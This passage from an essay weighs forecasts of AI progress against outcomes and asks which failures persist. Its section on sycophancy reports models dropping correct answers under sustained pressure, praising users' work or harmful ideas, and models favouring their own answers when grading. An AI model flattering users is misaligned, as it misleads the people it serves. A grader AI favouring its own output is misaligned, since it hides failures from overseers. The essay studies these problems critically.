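Marcus's first objection was reasonable at the time but has become less important. A model that had only memorized the answer about frogs would fail the same question about ducks, and current models solve much harder arithmetic problems that have never been published. His second objection has held up better. In 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up and make foolish mistakes, and it did. Alexander was right that the listed failures would be fixed, which is compatible with Marcus's correct forecast that there would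 be another list. However, each new list has needed harder questions than the last.

### Did forecasters expect too much?

Numerical forecasts of benchmark results show what well-informed people expected in general, which a bet or a list does not.

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares the first year's predictions with the results.

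| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: questions on 57 school and professional subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2: recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10: recognizing pictures that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecast for MATH was not cautious by the standards of the time. The best score was 6.9% when Steinhardt's forecasters started, and they expected it to almost double in a year. They expected it to pass 50% in 2025, but it did so in 2022.

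The only benchmark on which they overestimated progress was the one that measured resistance to deliberate tricks. One small shortfall is weak evidence, and fewer people were working on that problem. But it fits the later results well, since tricks that get a model to break its rules are among the reported failures that have become less severe but have not been fixed.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments). In 2025 the institute checked their forecasts on three AI benchmarks and on whether AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. The superforecasters'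 median date for the gold medal was 2035.

All of these people were too pessimistic about AI, and the superforecasters, who had the best general record, did worst. Superforecasters do well partly by relying on base rates and assuming that little will change, which works well for elections and wars. The same participants expected too much progress on some climate technologies, such as cheap green hydrogen, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

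The institute next set up a panel of more than 300 experts, whom it surveys repeatedly. In results published in November 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven famous problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is about 6% a year, and AI solved or substantially helped to solve one of the problems in the first year. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 6% chance do happen, but it is the same surprise as in 2022 and 2025.

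Forecasters were closer on most of the benchmarks that Epoch AI asked about for 2025, so they may be learning, but overall they have expected too little progress on benchmarks. By contrast, the dates that company executives gave for driverless cars and for the end of hallucinations were too early. I think both can be true because a benchmark score rises whenever a model succeeds at more of a fixed set of tasks, while an executive who promises the end of a failure is promising that it will hardly ever happen, in all the ways that customers use the product. Models have improved quickly on benchmarks but have been much slower to reach that level of reliability.

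### Failures that outlast gains in ability

Six of Queen and Zou's eleven findings on flattery and deception no longer held for newer models, about the same share as for reasoning (five of nine). These results only half support the idea that progress fixes a model's lack of ability but not its bad character.

Researchers call flattery by language models sycophancy, and the term covers several habits. One is to abandon a correct answer when the user objects, but that finding no longer holds. Another is to praise a piece of work more when the user says they like it, and this habit grew stronger. The Russian headline that models flatter more and more is therefore true of the second habit but not the first.

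Models may still give in to mistaken users, even though that failure seemed to be fixed. Huang (2026), in *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, had an AI model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. Every model tested gave in more often as the conversation went on, and emotional appeals were the tactic most closely linked with getting a model to give in. A short test would have missed much of this. A developer can fix the failure in the form that researchers measured and still leave it in long, emotional conversations.

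Huang also found that the reasoning some models write out before answering often still contained the correct position when the model gave it up in its answer. More knowledge would not help in such cases, because the model already has the correct position.

The more likely cause is what developers reward. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the chatbot was praising even harmful ideas. The company admitted that it had relied too much on users' immediate likes and dislikes, as Gubailovsky recounts. A study in *Science*, described by Fortune (2026), found sycophancy in all 11 systems it tested and showed that people trusted and preferred AI more when it justified their convictions. A company that removes the flattery may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't. In terms of the earlier example with 100 problems, extra effort raises the fix rate only if someone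 directs it at the problem, and here some of the effort encourages flattery.

Models that grade answers can also favour their own, a bias called self-preference. A separate study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability doesn't reduce this bias and can make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Though little known, the bias worries me because developers use models to grade other models during training and testing, and a biased grader can hide other failures, including its own.

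The third finding that strengthened is that a model asked for random numbers picks some much more often than others. Perhaps training a model to give the best answer makes it worse at a task where no answer should be better than another, though I don't know of a test that settles this. The failure hardly matters in practice, because a product can let the model run a one-line program that produces proper random numbers, even if the model still picks unevenly on its own.

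Three findings out of 50 are very few, and when a line is fitted to results from 20 models, some effects will seem to grow by chance. The evidence on flattery and self-preference is stronger because other studies agree. There is also a more general reason to expect some behavioural failures to last. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), says that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

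A model that learns to add properly in one setting can usually add in another, so one fix removes many failures. But if training against flattery works only in conversations like the training examples, developers have to anticipate each kind of conversation and fix it separately. Lindsey's statement is a judgment from inside one company and doesn't include a failure rate. Still, Anthropic gains nothing obvious by admitting this limitation, which would explain why one form of flattery could disappear while another became more common.

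### The opposite error

The opposite error, of treating a present failure as permanent, also deserves to be written out as an argument:

1. The system fails at a task that any person can do.
2. It fails because of what it is: a program that predicts text, without understanding any of it.
3. More data or computing power won't change what it is.

Therefore no system of this kind will ever do the task.

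This argument is better than its critics often admit. It is based on a cause, while the expectation of a quick fix usually isn't, and if the cause is real, no trend can overcome it. But it is hard to show that the cause produces that particular failure.

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He thought that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. The example was therefore bad evidence that they lack a proper model of the physical world, though he may still be right that they do.

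LeCun has also argued that small errors doom any system that writes one piece of text at a time, because they add up over a long answer. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors, as does the calculation for a car that must drive 100 miles without a mistake. Suppose that each line of a proof had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. A proof of 17 million lines would then come out right about once in 24 million attempts. Claude and Alpöge produced a correct proof of that length because the proof checker Lean rejects a faulty line and the model can try again. LeCun's argument still mostly holds for tasks that have no equivalent checker, such as giving good advice.

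The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the most careful version of the argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. Then the other person asks for help because a bear is attacking and she has only some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

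Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the message about the bear, and its answers were useless. Later models give sensible ones. They could reply that their point still stands, since the octopus might get lucky, or might have overheard a lot of conversations about bears, and still not know what a bear is. I think that is a fair defence of a claim about meaning. But if a system without understanding can give good advice about bears, we can't use its lack of understanding to predict which tasks it will fail at, or to forecast that a failure will last.

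In a more recent case, it was hard to tell a limit of the models from a flaw in the test. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Past a certain size, accuracy fell to zero, and many people took this as proof that the models couldn't really reason. Critics pointed out that a puzzle with *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767, more than the models had room to write down. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. The models failed even on some puzzles whose solutions would have fit, so lack of room doesn't explain every failure. But people who can reason also give up on writing out a thousand moves by hand, and most would rather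 write a program, so these failures don't prove that the models can't reason.

Sceptics also misjudge how soon failures will be fixed. The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his midterm exam in labour economics around the start of 2023. It got a D, and he bet that no AI would reliably get A's on his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm in March 2023. The failure was real and Caplan knew the subject thoroughly, but he couldn't tell from one grade how fast the models were improving without knowing what the previous model would have scored.

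Daily use may make this worse. As a model improves, its remaining failures stand out more, because users who rely on it keep running into them but don't notice the ones that have been fixed.

I think the best defence of the sceptics comes from Marcus, who has long argued that neural networks would need help from older, rule-based kinds of software. Language models now write programs, run calculators and check their proofs in Lean. Marcus regards this as a vindication, and he has a case. Some of the failures in arithmetic disappeared because developers gave the networks a tool that had been good at arithmetic since the 1940s, not because the networks got bigger. People who just want correct sums won't care how the failures were fixed, but it matters for forecasting the next fix, because no equivalent tool exists to stop a chatbot from flattering its users.
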